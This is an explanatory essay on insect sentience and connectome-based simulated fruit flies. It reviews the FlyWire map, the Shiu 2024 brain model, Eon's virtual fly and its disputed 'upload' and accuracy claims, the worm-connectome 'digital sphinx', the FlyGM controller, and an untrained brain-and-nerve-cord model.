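# Simulated fruit flies and the question of insect sentience

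## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is an insect about three millimeters long, and biologists have used it as a laboratory animal for more than a century. In October 2024 a consortium of laboratories published a map of the roughly 139,000 neurons in an adult fly's brain and of the synapses, or contact points, through which they signal to one another. Such a map is called a connectome. Researchers have turned this one into computer models, some of which now steer simulated bodies that walk, groom and feed. People who watch these virtual flies often ask whether they experience anything, and nobody is sure whether real flies do either.

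Logan Thrasher Collins made the claim at issue in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018), before a map of the whole adult fly brain existed. He wrote that if a "biologically accurate brain emulation" reproduces an insect's behavior in a virtual setting, it "may very well exhibit some form of consciousness". He based this on substrate independence, the idea that equivalent information processing produces the same experiences whether it runs in neurons or in silicon, and cited integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, in support. He allowed that substrate independence might be false. Collins wanted neuroscientists to build detailed virtual insects, which he thought feasible within 20 years, as a step toward emulating the human brain. He raised the possibility of consciousness mostly to warn that people might dismiss an emulated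 mind as a mere program and run experiments that make it suffer.

Collins's conclusion depends on three premises: the emulation processes information as the insect's brain does, equivalent processing brings equivalent experience, and insects have experiences. Collins argues at length that engineers could meet the processing requirement, and he offers a theory in defense of substrate independence, but he takes it for granted that insects have experiences. Substrate independence implies only that a copy has whatever experiences the original has, so if flies have none, a perfect copy of a fly has none either.

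So the claim runs two questions together:

- Is a successful simulation evidence that living flies feel?
- If living flies do feel, would the simulation feel as well?

Whether flies feel and whether a simulated fly feels are separate questions. Someone can fully accept substrate independence and still think that a working simulation teaches us nothing about whether flies feel. Another person might be confident that flies feel, perhaps because of experiments on injured flies, but deny that a program running on a graphics card feels anything. The two questions are easy to confuse while watching a video, because the virtual fly moves so much like a real one that it seems to be a fly, and its grooming looks as if the dust bothers it.

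### What it would mean for a fly to feel

An animal has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that animal. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, in particular experience that is good or bad for the one who has it, such as pain or comfort. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, distinguish a broad sense of the word, which covers any subjective experience, from a narrow sense, which covers only experiences that feel good or bad. *Near and Dear?*, a review of welfare concepts for animals distant from humans, cites one group of authors who go much further and hold that all living organisms are sentient. A headline about "insect sentience" can therefore mean much less than it seems to.

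The difference between the broad and narrow senses matters for flies. If a fly had a subjective experience of seeing green, but nothing felt bad to it, not even a burn, it would still fit Collins's phrase "some form of consciousness". But it couldn't suffer, so his warning about suffering would not apply to a copy of it.

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. It can occur with or without pain. The usual example of the latter, given in the veterinary review *Neuroanatomy of spinal nociception and pain in dogs and cats*, is surgery under general anesthesia, during which the nerves still encode the injury but the patient feels nothing. Pain can also occur without nociception, as in a phantom limb. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant experience and warns in its notes to the 2020 definition, reprinted in *Pain Perception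 and Modulation* (2025), that pain "cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons".

Suppose a fly touches a hot wire with one foreleg and pulls the leg back. Sensory neurons in the leg may have triggered a local circuit that contracted a muscle, without the fly feeling anything. The same circuit may have moved the leg while a second signal traveled to the brain and caused pain. Or the fly may have felt the heat but not minded it. A programmer can produce the same movement in a simulated fly with a rule that lifts a virtual leg whenever a temperature variable passes some limit.

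Even in people, who certainly feel pain, pain does not cause the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. An explainer from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023) describes how the signal splits in the spinal cord, with one path running straight back to the arm muscles and the other up to the brain. The hand is already moving before the burn starts to hurt.

Researchers who study animal pain therefore look for markers. A marker is a behavior or neural feature that counts as evidence of sentience without proving it. Brown and Birch, in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, describe the general strategy: commit to no single theory of consciousness at the start, test for many different markers, and let each result move one's degree of belief up or down. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. Write $S$ for "flies are sentient" and $B$ for an observed behavior:

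$$\frac{P(S \mid B)}{P(\neg S \mid B)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)} \times \frac{P(B \mid S)}{P(B \mid \neg S)}$$

The last fraction determines how much a behavior should change an observer's estimate. An animal will pull its leg off a hot wire whether it feels pain or has the reflex and feels nothing, so for withdrawal the fraction is close to 1. An observer who began with a 20% probability that flies are sentient stays at about 20%. If another behavior were three times as likely in a sentient fly as in an insentient one (the number is invented), the same observer's odds would rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or a probability of about 43%.

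Rethink Priorities, a research organization that surveyed the evidence on invertebrates, sorts behaviors in roughly this way. It holds that immediate withdrawal is nearly uninformative about good or bad experience, while long-term protection of an injury might be informative. This caution is fair because people disagree about how much likelier a behavior is in a sentient animal than in one that isn't, and there is no formula for resolving the disagreement.

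### Simulation, emulation and behavioral fidelity

A simulation is any model that reproduces some features of a system, with simplifications. An emulation is a simulation that reproduces the causal workings of a brain in enough detail to behave as the original would in new situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and requires an emulation to behave like the original "for the same underlying reasons".

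They illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because the diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

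Behavioral fidelity is how closely a model's behavior matches the animal's, whatever happens inside the model. This is separate from whether the model is an emulation. An animator who copies a real fly's joint angles frame by frame can match its behavior very closely for that stretch of film without any brain model. A careful attempt at emulation with a few wrong parameters might produce a simulated fly that can't stand or walk.

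Collins's claim requires both matching behavior and biological accuracy, and he set a high bar for accuracy. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simplified model neuron that sums its inputs, leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Collins judged integrate-and-fire models "almost certainly too far simplified" for an insect emulation. He wanted each neuron divided into compartments, with equations for the ion currents in each. He estimated that this would take about a million times as much computation, or some $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second for a fly.

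The best-known model of the whole fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, so by Collins's own standard his claim does not cover it. Zanichelli and colleagues scored brain models of several species on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them.

### The fly's nervous system

A fly's central nervous system consists of a brain in the head and a ventral nerve cord in the thorax. The cord is the insect counterpart of the spinal cord and coordinates the legs and wings. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) of the FlyWire project counted 139,255 neurons in the brain of one adult female. Papers that give a figure near 128,000 generally rely on an earlier release of the same map, from before the team had finished the visual areas. The cord is smaller, with about 33,000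 of the roughly 166,000 neurons in a separate map of a male fly.

More than half of the brain's neurons process vision and lie entirely within the visual areas. Only 32,388 lie entirely within the central brain, which contains two structures that often come up in arguments about insect experience.

The central complex is a group of structures in the middle of the brain that track the fly's heading and select its movements. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated how signals from each sense would spread through the wiring, and found that almost every neuron in the central brain lies close to at least one sense, except for those in the central complex. Those neurons get most of their input from one another, which fits a region that maintains an estimate of the fly's direction and doesn't just react to the latest stimulus.

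The mushroom body links odors with reward and punishment. Its wiring varies more from fly to fly than that of most of the brain. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the FlyWire map with an earlier partial map of another female's brain and reports that the FlyWire fly has almost twice as many cells of the mushroom body's most common type.

The brain controls the legs and wings through its descending neurons, which carry commands through the neck to the nerve cord. There are 1,303 of them, under 1% of the brain's neurons, and 2,362 ascending neurons carry signals the other way. This bottleneck makes it easier to build a virtual fly, because the builder can read out a few descending neurons and leave the leg movements to other software.

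Sensory neurons from a fly's leg enter the nerve cord, so a reflex there could in principle pull the leg away from a hot wire without the brain, much as the human withdrawal reflex runs through the spinal cord. The FlyWire map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, so a model built from it alone does not contain the circuit for this reflex.

### What a connectome contains and what it omits

The FlyWire map began as electron microscope images of a single brain cut into about 7,000 slices, each 40 nanometers thick. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and people spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The finished map gives each neuron's shape, the number of synapses it makes onto every other neuron, and a prediction of the chemical transmitter it releases.

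All of this is subject to error. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the images but could match fewer than half of the receiving ends to an identified neuron, so the published total of 54.5 million is an undercount. In their own analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues also ignore any connection with fewer than five synapses to screen out false detections, which leaves about 2.7 million connections.

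Each neuron's transmitter is a statistical guess based on the appearance of its synapses. These guesses are accurate overall but sometimes wrong for individual neurons. Modelers rely on them heavily because the transmitter determines whether they treat a neuron as exciting or inhibiting its targets.

The map's omissions are larger. It includes only chemical synapses because the images are too coarse to identify electrical ones, where current passes directly between cells. Electron microscopy also captures very little about receptors and ion channels, which govern how strongly a neuron responds to its inputs and how readily it fires, so two neurons with identical wiring could behave quite differently. Synapse counts don't make up for this missing information, because a single inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one.

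Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, often over seconds or hours. The fly has around 50 genes for the precursors of neuropeptides, one family of neuromodulators. The wiring diagram doesn't show where these chemicals go or what they do there.

Anyone simulating a brain from its connectome has to fill these gaps with assumptions. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, a single number sets the strength of every synapse, neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and electrical synapses are absent. The model also treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary excitatory transmitters. In a living fly, however, dopamine neurons carry signals of reward and punishment to the mushroom body and change what the fly learns about an odor. If anything feels good or bad to a fly, that chemistry is an obvious place to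 look for it.

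## Eon's virtual fly and the worm connectome that walked a fly's body

### A brain model with one adjustable number

Eon's virtual fly, which drew attention in March 2026, runs on a brain model from October 2024 that had no body. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, an untrained network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons built from an early release of the FlyWire map. The researchers switched on chosen sensory neurons and recorded which other neurons fired.

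Each model neuron $i$ has a membrane potential $v_i$ and an input variable $g_i$, which holds the fading total of recent signals from other neurons. Between spikes, two equations govern them:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

The resting potential $V_{\text{rest}}$ is −52 millivolts (mV). The constants $T = 20$ milliseconds (ms) and $\tau = 5$ ms set how quickly the potential and the input fade. Without input, a neuron drifts back to rest, which is the leak. If its potential climbs to −45 mV, it fires, drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms. After a delay of 1.8 ms, a spike in neuron $j$ changes the input of every neuron $i$ that it contacts:

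$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + w_{ji}, \qquad w_{ji} = s_j \, n_{ji} \, W_{\text{syn}}$$

Here $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the map, $s_j$ is +1 if $j$ excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and $W_{\text{syn}}$ is 0.275 mV for every synapse in the brain.

Suppose $j$ makes 100 excitatory synapses onto a neuron at rest. One spike from $j$ adds 27.5 mV to the neuron's input, but the input fades faster than the potential responds, so the potential rises by only about 4.3 mV, peaking about 9 ms later. The neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, so two such spikes arriving together would be enough.

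The signs come from the predicted transmitters. Shiu and colleagues took the most likely transmitter at each of a neuron's output synapses and gave the neuron a minus sign if more than half of those were GABA or glutamate, and a plus sign otherwise. Treating glutamate as inhibitory was somewhat risky, since it can excite or inhibit in flies and about 24% of the brain's neurons probably release it. When they reran the model with glutamate as an excitatory transmitter, bitter tastes stopped suppressing feeding, although they do suppress it in real flies.

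$W_{\text{syn}}$ is the only number they adjusted. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. The other constants came from earlier measurements and models. The exact setting did not matter much. At the chosen value, 91% of the model's testable predictions held, compared with 88% when they raised it by 30% and 85% when they lowered it by 30%.

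### What the model got right about feeding and grooming

Feeding is well suited to study with a model of only the brain, because the brain map includes the whole circuit. Taste neurons run from the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart, into the brain, and the motor neurons that move the proboscis start there. Shiu and colleagues focused on a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the proboscis.

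When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. They then shuffled the connection weights at random, keeping their overall distribution the same, and repeated the test on 100 shuffled brains. MN9 fired in only one of them. A model with scrambled connections like this is called a rewired control, and it tests whether the measured wiring matters. The real wiring had an advantage because they had tuned $W_{\text{syn}}$ to produce this response, but the gap is large for tuning alone to explain.

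Sugar on one side of the model fly also drove the MN9 on the opposite side harder, though nobody had tuned the model to do this. The result fits how living flies curve the proboscis toward food touching one leg.

The largest test used living flies. For each of 106 cell types in the feeding region, the team bred flies in which red light makes that cell type fire, then checked whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted a lift for 11 cell types, and 10 of them produced one. It predicted no lift for the other 95, but 4 of those moved the proboscis.

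The model made a more impressive prediction about taste neurons that carry a receptor named Ir94e. These respond to low salt, among other things, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies. In the model they suppressed MN9, an effect not previously known, though they could not cancel a strong sugar signal as bitter-sensing neurons could. The team then activated the same neurons in living flies and confirmed both the effect and its limit. Fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar water, but strong sugar water still triggered the response. Bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response even to strong sugar.

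The grooming tests began with 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, whose activity makes a fly brush its antennae with its forelegs. In the model, activity spread to the neurons that earlier experiments had identified as the grooming circuit, including the descending neurons that trigger the movement. Two groups of the antennal neurons connect directly to a key cell in that circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate the cell, and recordings from living flies matched this prediction. Someone reading the wiring diagram by eye would expect both groups to activate the cell, but the group with 78 probably has a weaker effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit the cell.

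Some of the model's failures also show what it leaves out. A cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in living flies but has almost no effect in the model. The researchers suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include. In Usnea alone, they blocked a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Another type, Phantom, seems to promote feeding by inhibiting other inhibitory neurons. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons have no ongoing activity to inhibit.

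These results are decent evidence that wiring, synapse counts and transmitter signs determine much of how two short circuits work. The model did not have to choose between behaviors, remember anything or move a leg.

### Where the 91% and the 95% come from

News coverage of this model included two accuracy figures. Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, announced the virtual fly in a thread on X. In that thread, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy".

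The number comes from the 2024 paper, in which Shiu and colleagues found that 91% of 164 model predictions agreed with laboratory results. A typical prediction is that activating some cell type will lift the proboscis, or that silencing another will make flies less likely to drink. The figure measures how often a brain model without a body was right about particular neurons, mostly in the feeding circuit, not how closely the virtual fly's behavior matched a real fly's.

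The accuracy across all 164 predictions also makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Most of the predictions come from the test of 106 cell types, and most cell types do not affect the proboscis. Always predicting "no lift" would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%, while the model was right for 101. Shiu and colleagues also report the accuracy excluding that test, 84%, which is probably the better number to remember.

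The 95% is harder to trace. Tangermann, in *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, attributes it to the 2024 research and describes it as accuracy in predicting the simulated fly's motor behavior. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, attributes it to the post with which Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross launched the video. The 2024 paper contains no overall accuracy of 95%. The figure likely comes from the nearest match, the paper's test of 106 cell types, where 101 correct answers make 95.3%. A 95% also appears in the paper's robustness checks, but it is the share of predictions that stayed the same after the team changed a setting, not a measure of accuracy.

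### How Eon's fly works

In Eon's video, a fly walks across sand toward slices of banana, stops to clean itself when dust builds up, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days after Andregg's thread, describes the system as a combination of existing parts. The brain is the 2024 model, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a model with 87 joints that another laboratory built from an X-ray scan of a fly. It runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates forces and contact.

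The system repeats four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, and software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg or the proboscis turns on sugar-sensing neurons. Virtual dust turns on touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the connectome over the next 15 ms.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons that Eon's team picked by hand. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, aDN1 triggers grooming of the antennae and MN9 triggers feeding.
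4. Controllers in the body convert those signals into joint movements for 15 ms. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

Most of what a viewer notices happens in the fourth step. Eon slightly modified NeuroMechFly's walking controllers, which had already learned to imitate a fly's gait. The brain model supplies something like "forward, a bit to the left", and the controller works out when each of the six legs should lift and land. In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord does this, but Eon's fly doesn't have one. Eon compares its output neurons to the steering wheel and pedals of a car, which let one predict the car's path without simulating the engine.

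The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to predict a path. It also implies that we can learn very little about the brain from the lifelike stepping, just as we can learn little about a driver from how smoothly the engine runs.

Vision contributes even less. Eon fed the brain model activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, but calls this activity "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Approaching objects can activate escape neurons in the brain model when it runs alone, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape response.

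Eon acknowledges other omissions in its post. The model does not learn, and it almost entirely omits hunger, arousal, mating state, hormones and neuromodulation. Its neurons lack the branching shapes and varied ion channels of real ones. The few output neurons stand in for more than a thousand descending neurons, many of which work in groups. Eon's team also had to set how strongly a given stimulus activates a sensory neuron and how sharply the fly turns for a given firing rate. They describe these settings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand".

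Eon's model doesn't include hunger, which matters a lot for how we interpret the simulated fly's eating. A living fly that has just eaten responds less to sugar than a starving one. Eon's fly would respond to its hundredth slice of banana much as it did to its first, because the model doesn't track whether the fly needs food.

### Whether anyone uploaded a fly

Andregg wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly" and called the result "a real uploaded animal". The word "upload" suggests that a particular fly now lives in a computer. In the same thread, Andregg acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons there. Instead, Eon connected NeuroMechFly to the brain activity that, according to Andregg, occurs when a fly wants to move in certain ways. He added that the virtual fly can't form long-term memories.

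He also wrote in the thread that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, that Eon takes seriously the possibility that it has experiences, and that Eon wants to give it a rich environment. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Eon thinks the fly is conscious in a limited way because it can smell and taste. Given the four steps above, "taste" here means that contact with a virtual object sets the firing rate of certain model neurons. The video doesn't help answer the philosophical question of whether that could ever be enough for experience.

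Several neuroscientists objected to the claim. Phonandroid reports that Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal thought Eon's post was not enough to support it, and that Alexander Bates of Harvard had expected a detailed account of the whole method. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu himself agrees that the virtual fly is not a full copy of a real one and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

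The most developed criticism comes from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking and grooming can hide the failures of a brain model. If the model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the body's controller still turns it into a clean step. The virtual world can hide failures too, because there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment, such as grooming when there is dust or eating when there is food.

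The brain model could be replaced with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk toward the food. The same body following these rules would produce much the same video, but nobody would call the rules a copy of a fly's brain.

This objection weakens the video as evidence, but it doesn't show that Eon's brain model plays no part in the fly's behavior. Eon says that the model's activity triggers the behaviors, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. The model also passed real tests in 2024. If Eon's team put a shuffled brain into the same loop and changed nothing else, the fly would probably fail to eat, since MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 shuffled brains when sugar-sensing neurons were active. Eon's post doesn't report such a test, which would take little work and provide better evidence than the video.

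The Carboncopies Foundation proposes judging the model instead by whether its internal activity matches a living fly's. It asks, for example, whether the digital fly's internal compass behaves like the real one, and whether the upload has the memories of the individual fly it came from. Eon's fly has no memories, so it fails the memory test.

### How much training went into Eon's fly

Published accounts of Eon's method conflict. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts and trained the networks to emulate a walking fly. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts an artificial network by trial and error until it earns a high score. Eon's post says that only the body controllers used imitation learning, in which a controller learns to copy example movements, and that the team set the links between brain and body by hand. Tangermann quotes Wissner-Gross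 as saying that the fly is "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology".

Eon's account is first-hand and more specific, so it is probably right about the links. Outsiders couldn't check it when the dispute began because Eon had released no paper or code.

The disagreement determines which criticism applies. If Eon trained the links, training could have made them turn any activity into walking, and the brain model might contribute nothing. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. If Eon set the links by hand, a random network would be less likely to produce walking, because it would need to activate the right output neurons at the right moments. In either case, the body's controllers would generate the leg movements.

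### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team posted *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), a demonstration of what trained links can do. The team connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm that has 302 neurons and no legs and moves by wiggling. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total.

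They built the worm part much as Shiu and colleagues had built their fly brain. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and the predicted transmitter set its sign. The simulated neurons had graded activity instead of spikes, because most of this worm's neurons don't spike.

The fly body had 148 sensors, which measured the angles and motion of its legs and trunk. The team routed their signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, so a neuron that detects chemicals in a worm might receive the angle of a knee. An artificial network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

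The team trained only this last network, the decoder, and left the worm's connections and the random sensory wiring unchanged. They used reinforcement learning to make the decoder reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies. After training, the hybrid walked with joint angles and leg coordination close to those of the flies it imitated.

Brunton and colleagues consider the result biologically meaningless, as they intended. They write that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm connectome, because all the learning takes place in the decoder. The connectome only has to turn incoming signals into activity varied enough for the decoder to use. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory similarly told The Transmitter that a network of about 300 neurons is rich enough for deep learning to find some mapping that moves a fly's legs reasonably well.

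So a lifelike gait is no evidence that the network behind it resembles a fly's brain, at least when someone has trained the connection between the network and the body. It is less clear how far the sphinx result applies to Eon's fly. If Eon set its links by hand, as its post describes, its fly has no trained decoder that reads the whole brain's output. But both projects have the weakness that the realistic leg movements come from a part outside the connectome.

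### What the reviewers objected to

The journal *eLife* published the paper with three reviews. All three reviewers thought the warning was worth giving, but they also found gaps in the argument. The version they reviewed does not include revisions in response to their comments.

The most serious gap is that Brunton and colleagues never ran the control that their explanation calls for. They claim that a random network would do as well as the worm's connectome, and the first reviewer asked them to show it by shuffling the worm's connections or by replacing the connectome with a random network or some other simple system. Without such runs, the claim is plausible but untested, which is slightly awkward in a paper about drawing conclusions too quickly from models.

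The control matters because the worm connectome might be contributing something. Two reviewers noted that worms crawl by rhythmic undulation and that walking is rhythmic too. The decoder could have found a real worm rhythm and adapted it to six legs. In that case the result would be slight evidence about how rhythmic circuits can drive different bodies. One reviewer doubted that the model was scientifically meaningless.

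Brunton and colleagues have a partial answer, since they attribute the strong cycles in the worm's activity to sensory signals from the stepping legs. The rhythm would then come from the body and feed back into it. Shuffling the connections in the worm's connectome would help to settle this, because if the body still walked just as well, the worm's own rhythm circuits would be irrelevant.

The reviewers also questioned how hard the task was. Copying a stretch of steady walking may require very little of the network in the middle, and the paper doesn't measure how difficult it is. One reviewer suspected that the worm connectome would do worse at visual navigation or at keeping track of a heading. That seems likely, because many kinds of network can produce rhythms, whereas a heading signal has to persist and update correctly as the animal turns.

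The reviews raise a question that applies well beyond this paper. Everyone knew the sphinx was nonsense because its makers had put a worm's connectome in a fly's body. If they had used a fly connectome and connected the senses correctly, but the model had still been wrong in some less obvious way, could anyone have discovered this from its results?

The sphinx's walking would not have revealed that its connectome came from a worm. One reviewer wondered whether a meaningful model would use only a few neurons for a given task, while the sphinx uses many. That could be a useful hint, but it is hard to see why a wrong model couldn't also use few neurons, or why a real brain must.

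Replacing the connectome with a scrambled one is a better test. If the behavior persists, the measured wiring wasn't needed for it. Testing the model against results it wasn't fitted to is better still, and the 2024 brain model is strongest here. Researchers could use it to predict what silencing a particular neuron would do, then silence that neuron in a living fly. Nobody could do this with the sphinx, because no living animal has worm neurons that move a fly's legs.

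### Trained flies with and without a connectome

Training can make a virtual fly move realistically without a connectome. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues at Janelia and Google DeepMind published one such model, flybody, in 2025, and Brunton and colleagues used its body for the sphinx. Flybody's own controllers are generic artificial neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning to copy real flies, and they produce realistic walking and flight.

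Flybody's walking is a baseline for other models. If a virtual fly with a connectome walks no better than flybody, its walking can't count in favor of the connectome. Models without a connectome also show that lifelike movement is easy to produce once there are recordings of real flies to copy.

In February 2026, a few weeks before Eon's video, a group at Tsinghua University tested whether a connectome adds anything to the same body. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, built a controller, FlyGM, around the FlyWire map. Every neuron $v$ has a state made of 32 numbers, and the matrix $H_t$ holds the states of all the neurons at time $t$. At each step the controller computes

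$$M_t = W H_t, \qquad H_{t+1}[v] = f_\psi\big(M_t[v],\, \eta_v\big)$$

The fixed matrix $W$ contains the signed synapse counts, which determine which neurons' states reach neuron $v$ and with what weight. A small artificial network $f_\psi$, the same for all neurons, then computes the new state of $v$. Each neuron has its own list of numbers $\eta_v$, which represents properties that the map leaves out, such as how excitable the cell is.

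Only the wiring in FlyGM is fixed. Training sets $f_\psi$, each neuron's $\eta_v$, an encoder that feeds sensory signals into the network, and a decoder that converts the output neurons' states into joint commands. FlyGM first learned to imitate flybody's own controller and then improved through reinforcement learning.

What makes FlyGM more useful than Eon's video is that Jin and colleagues ran the controls. They put three other networks through the same training. One was a rewired connectome, in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. Another was a fully random graph with as many neurons and connections. The last was a standard artificial network with more trainable parameters than FlyGM and no fly wiring. They then measured how far the fly's orientation strayed from its target, in degrees:

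| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM (real connectome) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random graph | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Standard network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best in every condition and learned fastest. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the rewired and random networks had connections of equal strength, while FlyGM had synapse counts and signs. Jin and colleagues also tested FlyGM without the strengths and signs and report that it still beat the alternatives, so the pattern of connections seems to help.

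The real connectome helps less than a reader might expect from the paper's emphasis on structure. On a straight path at 3 cm per second, scrambling it reduces accuracy by about two degrees. A viewer comparing the two flies side by side might not be able to tell which one has the real connectome. Only the random graph fails badly, and it does so only on the sharpest turn.

The connectome also has an odd role in FlyGM. Of the model's 1,253 input values for walking, 455 describe the path and orientation it should follow, so it doesn't choose where to go. It moves the joints to keep the body on that path, and in a living fly much of that work is done by the nerve cord, which the FlyWire map does not include. In Eon's fly, the connectome selects an action and ready-made controllers move the legs. That is closer to how a fly's brain and nerve cord share the work, though Eon has published no comparison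 like the one in the table.

Jin and colleagues also treat glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory, so the two teams give opposite signs to roughly a quarter of the brain's neurons. In the untrained 2024 model, making glutamate excitatory stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding. FlyGM walks, turns and flies with glutamate excitatory, presumably because its trained parts adapt to whatever signs the wiring has. An untrained model can't compensate this way, so a mistake in its wiring is more likely to affect the simulated fly's behavior.

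## An untrained wiring diagram that finds odors and learns to avoid them

FlyGM's trained parts can make up for errors in its wiring, so it is hard to tell how much of its behavior comes from the wiring alone. By contrast, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, fitted nothing. They ran a fly's connectome as a network of spiking neurons, connected it to a simulated body and recorded where it matched a real fly and where it didn't. Their virtual fly finds odors behind walls, and after a simulated punishment it turns away from those odors. This is probably the strongest case so far of a virtual fly whose behavior depends on the measured wiring, although a later rebuild of the model greatly reduced how much of that behavior can be attributed to the wiring.

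### A network with no fitted numbers

The connectome, BANC (short for Brain And Nerve Cord), comes from one adult female. Because it includes the nerve cord, a signal in the model can travel from a smell receptor to the motor neurons of a leg. The network has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. A few thousand of the "neurons" are glia and other cells that the team left in, but they hold only 0.07% of the output synapses.

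Each neuron follows the equations of the 2024 brain model. Every constant keeps its published value, including the synaptic strength that Shiu and colleagues tuned on another fly's brain.

Two fixed rules connect the network to NeuroMechFly, the body that Eon used. The input rule converts odor on each side of the head into firing in the smell receptors, and dark, looming shapes into firing in the visual neurons that detect approaching objects. The output rule converts the activity of each leg's motor neurons into the size of that leg's steps. As in Eon's fly, the body's ready-made controller produces the stepping rhythm.

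The output rule also steers. It reads the mushroom body output neurons, or MBONs, which push a fly toward an odor or away from it. Of the model's 104 MBONs, the team counted 75 as driving approach and 25 as driving avoidance. Every 50 ms the program subtracts the avoidance spikes from the approach spikes and scales the result to give a number $v$, the valence. A separate number $e$ measures how much the odor differs between the two sides of the head. When $v$ is positive, the program multiplies the steps on the side with the stronger odor by

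$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v$$

with a minimum of 0.3. Shorter steps on one side turn the fly toward that side, so it heads for the odor. When $v$ is negative, the program shortens the steps on the other side by the same formula, with $|v|$ in place of $v$, and the fly turns away.

The program takes $e$ directly from the virtual arena, without passing it through any neuron. A 1% difference between the two sides is enough to bring $|e|$ to its maximum of 1. So the rule already contains the direction of the odor, and the network supplies only $v$.

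### Fifteen pathways with known jobs

Before using the body, the team tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists know from living flies. For each pathway, they stimulated one group of neurons, measured the response in a target, and repeated the test in a rewired control. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target (or suppress it, for bitter taste), lose most of that effect in the rewired control, and meet a criterion the team had written down in advance.

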